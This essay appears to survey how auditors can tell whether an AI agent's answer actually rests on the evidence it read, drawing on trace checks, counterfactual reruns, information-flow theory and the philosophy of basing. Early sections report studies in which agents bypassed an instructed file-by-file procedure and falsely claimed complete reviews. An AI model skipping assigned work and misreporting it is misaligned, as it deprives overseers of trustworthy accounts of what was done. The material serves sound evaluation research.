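Other experiments show empty calls without isolating their cause. Wang, Peng and colleagues found that giving DeepEyes a crop raised the correct option's lead over its nearest rival by 0.41 on average, while an irrelevant substitute raised it by 0.36. Most of the gain came from making the call, whatever the picture contained. Hou and colleagues blame training rewards, including DeepEyes's, that depend on the final answer or on whether the model called a tool, but not on how it used the tool. Wang, Peng and colleagues also suspect the reward, but leave the matched training runs that would test this hypothesis to future work.

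There is even less evidence that an instruction in the prompt leads to empty lookups. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told agents to open each file individually, without scripts or helpers. Under the default wording, none of six models complied in any session. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure all ten times and bypassed it every time, typically by processing the files in a batch. Compliance rose to about 75% when Shin removed the tools that made batching possible. The models are now old, but the result is a reminder that an agent can skip a lookup and say it did it, which is easier than making an empty one.

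### Skipped files

Structural checks are good at catching that. Smyth and colleagues asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files in five scenarios, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting mathematical proofs. The collections ran from 100 to more than 500 files, and each fitted within the amount of text the models could process. A program then counted a file as touched if the tool results returned to the agent contained at least one line found only in that file.

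Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one assigned file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A language model then compared the agents' reports with the program's findings. The report was misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs: the agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% and did not disclose the gap in 27.5%. In the rest, the agent admitted that its review was partial. These rates can't be generalised to all agents' work, because the researchers made the scenarios demanding after simpler collections failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

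Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Comparing the assigned files with the tool results would have exposed all of these false claims, without any need to work out what the agents based their reports on.

In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent still received less than half of the lines. Smyth and colleagues therefore checked whether the agent had received every line needed to identify each defect. Agents reported the defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all of those lines, and 1.8% of the time when some were missing. This is good evidence that the reports generally depended on the files, because an agent could hardly have guessed where the defects were. In the other 16.8% of cases where the agent had received all the needed lines, it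 did not report the defect, even though a line-by-line check of what it had read would have passed.

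## Can any check on a single trace settle the matter?

Even the shop's strictest rule could not distinguish the agent that compared the dates of order 4417 from the agent that assumed the parcel was late. In October 2026, Zhang and Li proved more generally that no score computed from a single run can determine whether a correct answer depends on the evidence the agent read.

### Two agents, one trace

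The proof needs a definition of following the evidence. Let $s^*(E)$ be the answer that the data $E$ support, which is "late" for order 4417. A null edit to the data, such as changing the courier's name, leaves the supported answer unchanged. A reversal, such as changing the delivery date to 2 May, changes the supported answer, here to "on time". A withdrawal, such as deleting the delivery date, leaves no answer supported. Zhang and Li call an answer *evidence-grounded* if it stays the same after a null edit, changes to the newly supported answer after a reversal, and after a withdrawal either changes or comes with a statement that the data do not settle the question.

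The proposition is that for any trace $\tau$ and answer $a$ that an agent gives on evidence $E$, there are two agents, $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$, that both produce exactly $\tau$ and $a$ on $E$ but respond differently to some edited version of $E$. An evaluator is any function $M(\tau, a, c^*)$ of the trace, the answer and the answer key $c^*$. Using only the run on the original evidence, it returns the same result for both agents, so it cannot determine whether the answer is grounded.

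To prove this, suppose that the answer is correct and that the agent read the decisive evidence. A reversal then changes the result of at least one call in the trace. Let call $k$ be the first whose result changes, from $o_k$ to $o_k'$. Define both agents to follow the trace as long as they receive the observations in it. On the original evidence they always do, so both make the calls $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and answer $a$. On the reversed evidence, they make the same first $k$ calls because their inputs are the same until call $k$ returns. Both then receive $o_k'$ instead of $o_k$, so the trace no longer determines what they do and we can choose their next steps. Let $\pi$ investigate further and give whatever answer the data support, or report that the data support none. Let $\tilde\pi$ answer $a$ regardless.

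The answer $a$ is grounded for $\pi$ but not for $\tilde\pi$. Both agents give the evaluator the same $\tau$, $a$ and $c^*$. Since the evaluator is a function of these inputs, it returns the same verdict for both agents and is wrong about one of them.

For order 4417, $\pi$ is the agent that compares the dates and $\tilde\pi$ is the agent that presumes.

| What the order record contains | Agent that compares the dates | Agent that presumes |
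|---|---|---|
| Promised 3 May, delivered 6 May (the actual record) | "Late" | "Late" |
| Promised 3 May, delivered 2 May | "On time" | "Late" |
| Promised 3 May, no delivery date | "The record doesn't show" | "Late" |

An auditor with one trace sees only the top row. The proof applies to any function of the trace, so the auditor could be a program, an LLM judge or a panel of experts. Adding the agent's written reasoning to the trace would not help, because we can define both agents to write the same reasoning on the original evidence.

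An answer is grounded only if the agent read the decisive evidence. If a complete log shows that nothing from the order record reached the agent, the answer is not grounded, just as when a structural check fails. A single trace can therefore rule out grounding, but confirming it requires further knowledge of the agent.

Real agents also differ in this way. On one of Zhang and Li's questions, about which gene marks a type of cell, all sixteen runs on the original data gave the right answer. But when the researchers swapped the values of two genes, only five runs gave the answer that the changed data supported.

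### Knowledge that escapes the proof

The proposition is close to trivial mathematically. One run doesn't determine the function that maps an agent's evidence to its answers, just as one point doesn't determine a curve. The proof relies on allowing the agent to be any function, so anyone who can rule out some functions may learn more from the same trace.

Suppose the shop replaces the model's last step with ordinary code that reports "late" if the delivery date is after the promised date and "on time" otherwise. An auditor who has read that code, and can see in the trace that both dates went into it, knows what the system would have answered for any other pair of dates. The auditor can therefore rule out the presuming agent as an explanation of the trace.

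Engineers who monitor running software use the same kind of knowledge. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) calls a monitor "black-box" if it treats every behaviour as possible, and "gray-box" if it uses information about which traces the system can actually produce. A gray-box monitor can settle some properties that a black-box monitor can't.

A language model's parameters fix the probability of every answer to every prompt, so a developer who has all of them knows the model's mechanism in one sense. But working out those probabilities by inspecting billions of numbers is impractical. In practice, the developer has to find out what the model would do with a different order record by giving it one, which requires another run.

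The other runs also have to come from the same deployment, which *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) defines by six components: the model with its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment, including the users. Changing any of them may change the runs. If the shop rewrote its prompt last week, traces from last month are evidence about a different deployment.

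An archive of old traces may already contain useful comparisons. Suppose the agent answered "late" for order 4417 and "on time" for order 4418, which arrived a day early. This is some evidence that the answers depend on the dates, but the two customers may have worded their questions differently, and the agent may have relied on the wording. If the archive contains only orders that really were late, both agents answer "late" every time, so a thousand traces would be no more useful than one for telling the agents apart.

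### Noninterference

Computer scientists met the same obstacle when they tried to define what it means for a system to keep a secret. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) starts from *trace properties*, which are sets of permitted traces. A system satisfies a trace property if all of the system's traces are in the set. One example is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file. Anyone can check this rule one trace at a time, as with structural checks such as "a lookup of the order precedes the answer".

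*Noninterference*, a policy that Goguen and Meseguer introduced, is different. It requires that commands from users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. For a deterministic system with the set of traces $T$, Clarkson and Schneider write it as:

$$\forall t \in T \;\; \exists t' \in T: \quad \mathrm{ev}_{\mathrm{Hin}}(t') = \varepsilon \;\wedge\; \mathrm{ev}_L(t) = \mathrm{ev}_L(t')$$

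Here $\mathrm{ev}_{\mathrm{Hin}}$ is the sequence of high-clearance inputs in a trace, $\varepsilon$ is the empty sequence, and $\mathrm{ev}_L$ is the sequence of events that low-clearance users can see. For every trace, the system must also have a trace that contains no high-clearance inputs and looks the same to low-clearance users. Whether the policy permits a trace therefore depends on which other traces the system has, so we can't check the policy by examining traces one by one.

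Clarkson and Schneider call a policy of this kind a *hyperproperty*, which is a set of sets of traces. It specifies which whole systems are acceptable, rather than which individual traces. Every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty and not a trace property. They don't claim this for all such policies, because the term has no agreed definition, but they believe that information flow is tied to "correlations between (not within) executions".

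The shop wants the opposite of noninterference, because it wants the order record to affect the answer. But no trace property captures this either. Suppose that there are only two possible records and two possible answers, and that everything else about the run is fixed. This gives four possible traces:

| | Answers "late" | Answers "on time" |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered 6 May | $t_1$ | $t_2$ |
| Delivered 2 May | $t_3$ | $t_4$ |

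A deterministic agent produces one trace from each row. The agent that compares the dates produces $t_1$ and $t_4$, and the agent that presumes produces $t_1$ and $t_3$. A third agent always gives the wrong answer, so it produces $t_2$ and $t_3$.

Suppose there were a set $P$ of traces such that an agent's answer depended on the record exactly when all of the agent's traces were in $P$. The comparing agent's answer depends on the record, so $P$ contains $t_1$ and $t_4$. The perverse agent's answer also depends on the record, so $P$ contains $t_2$ and $t_3$. But then $P$ contains both traces of the presuming agent, whose answer does not depend on the record, so no such set exists.

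For a deterministic agent, dependence means that two possible runs have the same task but different records and different answers. A single trace has only one record and one answer, so it can't show this difference. Together, $t_1$ and $t_4$ prove that the agent's answer depends on the record. The perverse agent also passes this test, so an auditor who wants to know whether the agent *follows* the record must also check that each answer is the one the record supports.

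Proving that a conclusion doesn't depend on the record is harder. If the auditor had changed the delivery date from 6 May to 7 May, the comparing agent would have said "late" both times, since both dates are after 3 May. Two runs with the same answer show only that this change made no difference. To prove that no change would make a difference, an auditor would have to test every possible record or know how the agent reaches its answer.

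Clarkson and Schneider call a policy *2-safety* if every violation of it shows up in some set of at most two finite traces. Self-composition, a standard way to verify such policies, joins a program to a copy of itself with all the variables renamed. This turns a question about two runs into a question about one run of the combined program. The shop could similarly run its agent on the real record and on an edited one, and store both runs in a single log. An ordinary program could then check that the answers differ in the right way.

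### Making the second run

The original trace is still needed. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) defines every effect as a contrast with the actual run, so the developer's record of that run limits which effects anyone can estimate later.

According to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), an auditor can restart a run exactly from partway through if the trace contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts. For order 4417, the auditor would restore the prompt as it stood just after the lookup, change "6 May" to "2 May", and let the agent continue. If the trace is missing something that affects the rest of the run and the auditor can't restore it, such as the state of an outside website, the restart is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

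Replaying only the tool calls is not enough to settle the matter. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) describes agents that answer technical questions with a simulation program. The study repeated all 11,007 simulator calls from 5,773 logged runs and compared the last report with the stored one in 5,009 cases. Of these, 4,971 were identical and the rest differed only in the order of the lines. This is good evidence that the logged observations are genuine, but it can't establish whether the agents' answers depended on them, because the agents were not run again.

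A single pair of runs can also mislead, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. An agent may give different answers in two runs on identical evidence, so a different answer after an edit could be due to chance. The auditor needs several runs on each version to see whether answers differ more often between versions than between runs of the same version.

Kwok and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested whether agents that inspected the evidence for a database fault also needed it. They reran each task and, whenever a call first revealed an item on the accepted path from fault to symptom, replaced the result with a notice that access was restricted. Agents that had counted as grounded changed their diagnoses at only a modest rate. The researchers concluded that their measure shows that an agent covered the path, not that it needed each item on it. They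 suggest that agents may have found the same information elsewhere, but did not verify this. They also didn't repeat the runs without masking, so they can't separate the effect of the missing evidence from chance.

The notice itself may have affected the agents, since a refusal of access is unusual in the middle of an investigation. Similarly, a run with a missing step is unlike those the system normally produces, so *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* samples a new version of the step instead of deleting it. In the shop's case, changing a date to another plausible date is likewise a cleaner test than blanking out the record.

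### How much one correct answer is worth

Often an auditor has one trace and no chance to run the agent again. The proposition rules out certainty, but the trace may still change how probable it is that the agent used the data. Let $U$ mean that the agent used the data and $C$ that its answer is correct. Bayes' theorem gives:

$$P(U \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(C \mid U)\,P(U) + P(C \mid \neg U)\,P(\neg U)}$$

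Suppose the auditor starts from even odds, so $P(U) = P(\neg U) = 0.5$, and an agent that uses the data is right 95% of the time. If $g$ is the success rate of an agent that does not use the data, the formula reduces to:

$$P(U \mid C) = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + g}$$

The result depends heavily on $g$. Two of the values below are success rates that Zhang and Li measured by asking Claude models ten multiple-choice questions about genes without giving them the data, first with the real gene names and then with arbitrary identifiers.

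| What the agent has to answer | Success without the data, $g$ | Calculation | Probability that it used the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene questions with real names | 0.87 | 0.95 / 1.82 | 52% |
| The same questions with names hidden | 0.27 | 0.95 / 1.22 | 78% |
| A random six-digit code | 0.000001 | 0.95 / 0.950001 | 99.9999% |

On the questions with real names, a correct answer is very weak evidence that the agent used the data, because an agent that ignored the data would probably have been right too. A wrong answer would be stronger evidence, lowering the probability that the agent used the data from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.13), or about 28%.

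The auditor's initial estimate also matters, although less for the code. If the auditor had initially put the chance that the agent used the data at only 20%, a correct answer on the named questions would raise it to 21%, while a correct six-digit code would still raise it above 99.999%.

Several correct answers are stronger evidence than one. Suppose an agent uses the data on either all of ten questions or none of them, and its successes on different questions are independent. When the names are shown, each correct answer multiplies the odds that the agent used the data by 0.95 / 0.87, or about 1.09. Ten correct answers multiply the odds by about 2.4, which raises a probability of 50% to 71%. When the names are hidden, each correct answer multiplies the odds by about 3.5, and ten make it almost certain that the agent used the data.

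The shop learns more from one trace in which the agent correctly contradicts a customer than from many in which it correctly agrees. Suppose the presuming agent says "late" 99% of the time, whatever the record contains, the comparing agent gives the answer the record supports 95% of the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. If the parcel was late and the agent answers "late", the probability that it compared the dates is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99), or 49%. If the parcel was on time and the agent answers "on time", the probability is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01), or 99%.

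These calculations are consistent with the proposition. An agent could answer "482913" whatever the record contains, and if the code happens to be 482913, its trace can match that of an agent that read the code. The proof requires only that such an agent could exist. Bayes' theorem also takes into account how likely it is, and the agent would have only a one-in-a-million chance of giving the right code.

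However, the auditor can't get $g$ from the trace. Zhang and Li had to run models without the data to learn that it was 87% or 27%, and the value for the code comes from knowing how the code was generated. So even a probability based on "one trace" relies on knowledge of other runs or of the mechanism.

A matching value is also narrower evidence than it looks. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* breaks its agents' accuracy on 137 numerical questions into stages:

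$$\text{accuracy} = p \cdot s \cdot c + \text{unsupported}$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs in which one of the agent's own simulations printed the correct value. Of those, $s$ is the share in which the agent saw the value, and of those, $c$ is the share in which it chose the matching answer. The last term covers correct answers that agents gave without seeing the value, by guessing or picking the nearest option. But some answers counted under $c$ may also be guesses that happened to match a value on the screen. The correct number can also appear in a printout as the value of some other quantity. For example, a printout of 200 random three-digit numbers has about a 20% chance of containing any particular one.

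Some system designs use long random values because they avoid most of these coincidences. But an agent can copy a value without reasoning from it, as with the refund identifier R42. An agent that quotes a random reference number from the order record may still have assumed that the parcel was late.

### The debasing demon

Philosophers have a more extreme version of the presuming agent. In 2010, Jonathan Schaffer proposed a "debasing demon" that can leave a person's beliefs true but breaks the link between them and the evidence, unlike Descartes' demon, which makes beliefs false. In an example of Schaffer's quoted in Tana's *The Debasing Demon* (2025), the demon makes a man believe, through a blind guess or wishful thinking, that he has hands, while leaving him with the impression that he believes it because he can see them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the man's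 reasons may remain perfectly adequate, but his belief isn't based on them.

Bondy and Carter's *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon* sets out the three premises of Schaffer's argument: knowledge requires a belief properly based on the evidence, any belief can arise on an improper basis, and when one does, it can always seem afterwards to have had a proper basis. If the premises hold, the debasing demon threatens even "I exist", the belief that survives Descartes' demon, because a person could hold that true belief as a mere guess.

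The presuming agent is in much the same position as the demon's victim. Its answer is correct, the dates in its prompt are adequate evidence, and it may write a sound argument from those dates to its answer. But the victim is examining his own beliefs from the inside, while the shop can edit the record and run its agent again.

Philosophers disagree about whether the demon is possible and whether it would matter. *Debasing Skepticism Refuted* (2015) accepts that it is possible but denies that it strengthens the case for scepticism. Bondy and Carter argue that it is not possible at all. On their reading, the demon first makes someone hold a belief for a bad reason, then makes her think she holds it for a good one, while the belief continues to rest only on the bad reason. They argue that none of the main accounts of basing allows this:

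- On one doxastic account, thinking that something is a good reason for a belief is enough for the belief to rest on it. The victim thinks this of the good reason, so her belief rests on the good reason after all.
- On another doxastic account, a belief can rest on a reason only if the person thinks the reason is good. The victim does not think this of the bad reason, so her belief does not rest on it.
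- On causal accounts, not every cause of a belief counts as its basis. Bondy and Carter adopt the condition that the reason must produce or sustain the belief through the person's own habits of thought. The demon's interference bypasses those habits, so again the belief does not rest on the bad reason.

They also question the demon case's assumption that what a belief rests on is independent of how the person would justify it. They argue that someone who sincerely declares her reasons is taking a position that others can criticise, not just offering a hypothesis about her own mind. If a sincere declaration settles what the belief rests on, the demon cannot separate what it rests on from how she would justify it.

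Cunningham, in *The Basis of Debasing Scepticism*, replies that the demon doesn't have to supply a bad reason. It could sustain the belief through prejudice or wishful thinking, so that the belief rests on no reason at all. Showing that the belief doesn't rest on a bad reason would then not show that it rests on a good one. He adds that the causal condition gives the demon another method, which is to sustain a belief in a way that bypasses the victim's habits of thought. He also argues that the view that approving of a reason is enough needs an exception for self-deception. A prejudiced person may sincerely think that some piece of evidence is decisive, even though prejudice sustains the belief.

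Cunningham's reply is stronger in the shop's case. On some of Bondy and Carter's arguments, an agent's answer rests on a reason if the agent approves or declares that reason. Only those arguments would imply that the presuming agent's answer rests on the dates. Even if one of them were right, the agent would still answer "late" for a parcel that was on time.

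## Is it enough that the evidence caused the conclusion?

The presuming agent's answer about order 4417 does not rest on the delivery dates, because the dates had no effect on it. The simplest remedy is to require that the evidence cause the conclusion. Turri argues in *Believing For a Reason* that nobody can believe something for a reason unless the reason causes the belief. He imagines a master butcher who can judge the weight of meat by eye as reliably as a digital scale. The butcher sees that a scale reads 25 pounds for a slab of meat, and he can also tell by eye that it weighs that much. He forms his belief for only one of these reasons. Something must explain which one, and Turri argues that causation does and that no rival theory proposed so far can. If the scale's reading made no difference to the butcher's belief, it was not his reason.

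Some philosophers deny that evidence must cause a conclusion for the conclusion to rest on it. They usually cite the example of a superstitious lawyer who has good evidence for a belief that only his superstition sustains. Even philosophers who accept the causal requirement agree that causation alone is not enough.

### What starts a belief and what sustains it

A reason can cause a belief by starting it or by sustaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a sustaining cause to a rope that holds up a hanging plant. Paul Moser's account, as the encyclopedia presents it, requires a sustaining cause. On this account, a person's belief rests on a reason if her acceptance of the reason and her association of it with the belief sustain the belief "in a nondeviant manner." This association involves a direct awareness that the reason supports the belief, which she need not put into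 words.

The difference matters when someone's reasons change. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a person believes that every great poet is a revolutionary and that Pablo Neruda was a revolutionary, and concludes that he was a great poet. She then realises that this inference is invalid, but she also comes to believe that Neruda won the Nobel Prize in Literature and that everyone who wins it is a great poet. She believes throughout that Neruda was a great poet, but her belief now rests on the prize.

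The basis of an agent's conclusion can change in the same way. The shop's agent might write "probably late" before the lookup and then compare the dates. Its conclusion began as a guess, but by the time it replies to the customer, the conclusion may rest on the dates. An early guess in a trace therefore doesn't prove that the final answer rests on that guess.

### Sylvia and the spilled tea

The standard counterexample to a simple causal account comes from Alvin Plantinga. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, becomes rattled and drops his cup of tea, which scalds his leg. He then believes that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause this second belief but is not his reason for it; his reason is the pain. Philosophers call a route like this a deviant causal chain.

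Agents can have deviant chains too. Suppose the record of order 4417 is so large that the agent's next call, to the courier's website, times out. The agent ignores the dates in the record, takes the error message as a sign of trouble with the delivery, and answers "late". With a smaller record, the call would have gone through, the courier's page would have shown "delivered", and the agent would have answered "on time". The record supports the answer and the answer depends on the record, so this case meets both halves of the definition of basing that combined Wang and colleagues' labels, even though the answer rests on the error message.

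Moser's account excludes such cases only by including the word "nondeviant". McCain (2011) points out in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation* that Moser thereby acknowledges the problem but makes no progress on it. McCain, Ru Ye and Turri have each tried to say what makes a causal chain deviant.

### McCain: direct causes

McCain starts from James Woodward's theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if an intervention on the first, which affects the second by no other route, would change the second. On McCain's account, a belief rests on a set of reasons if three conditions hold:

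1. Each reason is a *direct cause* of the belief. Changing the reason can change the belief even while we hold every other relevant factor fixed, including any intermediate steps.
2. Each reason is an *actual cause*. In the case as it happened, taking the reason away would change the belief, once we set aside backup causes that would have taken over.
3. The reasons are strong enough together. If they remained and all the belief's other direct causes disappeared, the person would still hold the belief.

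McCain illustrates the difference between direct and actual causes with a fire. Someone plants an incendiary device, which malfunctions, but a short circuit happens to produce a spark that starts a fire. The short circuit is an actual cause of the fire but not a direct one, because it works only through the spark. The device failed, so it is not an actual cause, but it is a direct one because it could start a fire without a spark.

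In Plantinga's case, seeing Sylvia fails the first condition. If we hold the scald fixed, changing whether the man saw Sylvia does not change his belief that his leg hurts. The pain meets all three conditions. The conditions also give the right result for the shop's agent, because if we hold the error message fixed, changing the record does not change the agent's conclusion.

The drawback is that basing is no longer transitive. Suppose Sally infers *q* from *p*, and then *t* from *q*. Her belief in *p* affects her belief in *t* only through her belief in *q*, so *t* is not based on *p*. McCain accepts this, but says that *t* still depends on *p* because Sally is justified in believing *t* only if she is justified in believing *q*, which she bases on *p*.

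Flowerree, in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, argues that on this account no belief rests on evidence. Evidence makes a claim seem true, and the person's disposition to believe what seems true then produces the belief. If we hold the seeming and the disposition fixed, changing the evidence doesn't change the belief. Whether a belief counts as resting on evidence therefore depends on which intermediate steps we count. McCain counts mainly mental states such as beliefs, perceptions and desires. This choice matters even more for a language model, because if we hold the activity of its last layer fixed, nothing in the prompt can affect the next word. An auditor could avoid this problem by counting only items in the trace, such as observations, notes and the answer.

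### Ye: seeing the connection

In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye holds that a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it. She calls this "causation caused by believing". She thinks it is a mistake to look for deviance in the route from reason to belief, because what matters is why the reason causes the belief.

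Ye explains this with a computer mouse. Pressing the button triggers a change on the screen, but only because engineers built the computer so that it would. The press is the *triggering cause* and the engineers' work is the *structuring cause*. Similarly, a reason triggers a belief, and it can do so because the person thinks it supports the belief. The man with the scalded leg does not think that Sylvia's presence is evidence that his leg hurts, so his belief does not rest on seeing her.

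Ye considers a simpler version, in which the reason and the view about support cause the belief together, and rejects it because of another deviant chain. Someone thinks that it is hot and that this supports the claim that she is perspiring. These thoughts excite her, the excitement makes her perspire, and she notices it. Ye's own account may not exclude this case, since the thought about support also helped the thought about heat have its effect.

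Ye's account allows basing over several steps, which fits ordinary judgments about chains of reasoning better than McCain's does. But it may demand too much of young children, who base beliefs on experience without having views about evidence. Ye replies that a view about support need not be explicit or use the concept of evidence. She adds that proper basing requires this view to be justified. If a detective thinks his evidence points to the suspect only because of a tea-leaf reading, his belief rests on the evidence, but not *properly*.

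### Turri: habits of thought

Turri's account relies on the difference between a result that shows a thing's abilities at work and one that merely happens because of them. A microwave oven normally boils a cup of water by heating it with microwaves. In a faulty oven, the microwaves might instead set fire to a wire, and the fire might boil the water. Only the first result *manifests*, in Turri's term, the oven's power to boil water. Likewise, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes the belief in a way that manifests the person's cognitive traits, which are habits such as trusting what one sees or making a certain kind of inference. Bondy and Carter use this causal condition against the debasing demon.

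The man with the scalded leg has a habit of believing that he is in pain when he is, but that habit explains only the last link in the causal chain from Sylvia to his belief. He has no habit of inferring pain from Sylvia's presence, so the chain as a whole does not manifest his traits. Turri adds that if the man did have such a habit, his belief would plausibly rest on seeing her.

Ye offers a counterexample. Joe always runs when he believes he is late for class, and always believes he is running when he runs. So he has a habit of believing he is running when he believes he is late, but being late is not his reason for believing he is running. Turri could answer that the habit is not purely cognitive, because it includes running. Ye replies that normal reasoning also passes through physical events in the brain. This reply is not decisive, because reasoning may consist of those brain events,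 whereas running is a separate act.

The three accounts also differ on malfunctions. Suppose a malfunction in someone's brain makes her belief that all humans are mortal cause her belief that she is mortal, although she doesn't see the connection. Ye considers this deviant. It is also deviant on Turri's account, because a random malfunction does not manifest a habit. McCain holds that abnormal wiring does not matter as long as the reasons directly cause the belief at the level of mental states.

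| Case | McCain | Ye | Turri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Sylvia leads to the belief that his leg hurts | Not based | Not based | Not based |
| A good reason leads to a belief two inferences later | Dependent, but not based | Based | Left open |
| A good reason directly causes a belief through a glitch | Based | Not based | Not based |
| Joe's belief that he is late leads to the belief that he is running | Not based | Not based | Based, according to Ye |

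### Influence through the wrong feature

Under Woodward's theory, one thing is a cause of another even if it changes only the other's probability. By that standard, almost everything an agent reads is a cause of its answer. A language model calculates the probability of each next word from the whole prompt, so a different courier's name in the order record would probably change the chance of "late" slightly, perhaps from 97.1% to 97.0%. An auditor therefore shows very little by showing only that the record had some effect on the answer.

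A large effect can also come from the wrong feature of the record. Late parcels tend to collect extra tracking events, so a model might learn to answer "late" whenever a record is long. It might also base its answer on whichever record it read last, or agree with the customer because a note in the record is written in an alarmed tone.

Features of a prompt other than the evidence itself can have large effects on a model's conclusion. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave models false claims that conflicted with their prior knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B gave the false answer 90% of the time when the prompt stated the claim authoritatively, for example that the grass is "definitely" purple, and 14% of the time when the prompt called the same claim an unverified rumour. Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, because a rumour is weaker evidence.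 But on questions about countries and states, adding sentences that contained no information, such as statements that each place is itself, reduced the effect of the authoritative wording from 0.454 to 0.120 for countries and from 0.492 to 0.065 for states. Irrelevant padding reduced it similarly.

McCain's account can handle the agent that relies on length, but only if the auditor treats the record's dates and its length as separate factors. If the whole record is one factor, the answer meets all three conditions. If the factors are separate, changing the dates while keeping the length the same has no effect, so the answer rests on the length. An auditor who wants to know whether the dates mattered should therefore change only the dates.

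Turri extends his account from people to any system with stable features that let it produce a kind of result in normal conditions. If a coffee machine catches fire and the fire happens to brew a perfect pot, the machine gets no credit. The account doesn't require an agent to have beliefs, so it is the easiest of the three to apply. It would exclude the answer that came from a time-out, because the time-out is an accident. But a learned tendency to associate long records with late parcels is a stable feature, so on Turri's account the other agent's answer probably does rest on the record's length. The shop would also want the agent's habit to be a good one. On Ye's account, the agent would need something like a belief that long records indicate lateness, and it is unclear whether a learned association is enough.

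Reasoning can be bad even when no feature of the evidence is at fault. In Flowerree's example, an employer called Chet correctly judges Trayvon's application to be poor, based on its real weaknesses, but he would have read the same file differently if the applicant's name had sounded white. Race is not one of Chet's premises, but it affects what he concludes from the evidence. Flowerree argues that Chet's belief meets McCain's conditions even though he is not reasoning well. A hiring agent with the same bias could leave a trace that cites only real weaknesses, so an auditor would have to change the name to detect the bias.

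### Data-flow tracking

Software can follow some causal routes automatically. Data-flow tracking marks data from a chosen source, then marks whatever a program computes from it. Security engineers use it to follow untrusted text, for instance to stop a web page from influencing a payment. Wang and colleagues observe that security engineers call a retrieved passage a "taint source," while citation researchers call it evidence.

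If the shop marks the order record, the mark spreads to the prompt that contains it and then to everything the model writes in reply. The agent that compares the dates and the agent that presumes therefore both produce marked answers. Even an unrelated reply, such as a recipe, would be marked. A mark thus shows only that the data could have influenced the answer. The same is true in ordinary code, where multiplying the marked length of a delay by zero gives a marked result, even though the result is zero whatever the delay was. Marking this broadly is sensible for security, where missing a dangerous influence is worse than marking too much.

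An auditor can learn more from a missing mark than from a present one. If the tracking covers every route from the record to the answer, including those where the data only determines which branch the program takes, an unmarked answer cannot depend on the record.

### Forgotten evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that people can be justified in believing something on the basis of reasons they have forgotten. Most people can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, but they still seem justified in believing it. If a justified belief must rest on a reason, perhaps this one rests on the forgotten reason that started it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a competing intuition that people can't be justified in a belief if they no longer have any reason for it. It also suggests that people may have a present reason, which is that they feel sure and such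 feelings have usually proved reliable.

A language model's prior knowledge resembles a case of forgotten evidence, because training changes the parameters but the model doesn't keep the documents. Agents can also forget within a run, as Codex may when it replaces a long history with a shorter one. Suppose the shop's agent reads the dates in the record and writes the note "order 4417 arrived late", and the harness then removes the record to save space. Twenty steps later, the agent tells the customer that the parcel was late. The answer rests on the dates if a conclusion rests on what started it, but on the note if it rests on what sustains it. Using McCain's distinction, we can say that the answer is based on the note and depends on the record through the note.

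An auditor has to test these two links separately, changing the record before the agent writes the note to see whether the note rests on the record, and changing the note to see whether the answer rests on the note. If the auditor changes the record after the harness has removed it, the change will have no effect unless the agent looks the record up again, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the dates never mattered. Similarly, if the courier corrects the delivery date later, the agent may keep repeating the old conclusion, which it can't check from a note that says only "late".

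Wang and colleagues therefore include the lineage of stored memories in what a trace should record. They also warn that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. The shop could measure how often the agent's notes match the records they came from. That measurement would serve the same purpose as a person's experience that her memory is usually right.

### Measurements inside the model

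Researchers with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the reply, can look for signs that it drew an answer from the prompt or recalled it. *InterpDetect* (2025) uses two scores to detect false statements by models that answer from retrieved documents. The External Context Score finds the passages to which parts of the model called attention heads attend most, and measures how close in meaning they are to the response. The Parametric Knowledge Score estimates the contribution of the feed-forward layers, another part of the model, as a measure of stored knowledge. *LLM Microscope* (2025) explains how to compute it at layer $\ell$:

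$$\mathrm{PKS}_\ell = \mathrm{JSD}\left(p_\ell^{\text{before}},\; p_\ell^{\text{after}}\right)$$

Here $p_\ell^{\text{before}}$ and $p_\ell^{\text{after}}$ are the next-word probabilities derived from the activations before and after the feed-forward layer, and JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the two distributions differ.

Neither score would establish what happened with order 4417. A feed-forward layer could change the probabilities by recalling a fact or by helping to compare the two dates. A model could also attend to the dates and write something close to them in meaning without using them to decide. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) instead examines the most likely words and the corresponding activations at each step of the response to estimate how far the model is drawing on context or on stored knowledge. It found that training a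 model to copy more increased its reliance on context and reduced its reliance on stored knowledge. But this kind of measure works best when the two sources suggest different words, and in the shop's case both suggest "late".

Another approach is to check whether the model already had an answer before it wrote its reasoning. Researchers do this by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts something from the model's activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used probes to predict the final answers of five small models just before they began their written reasoning. It reports AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

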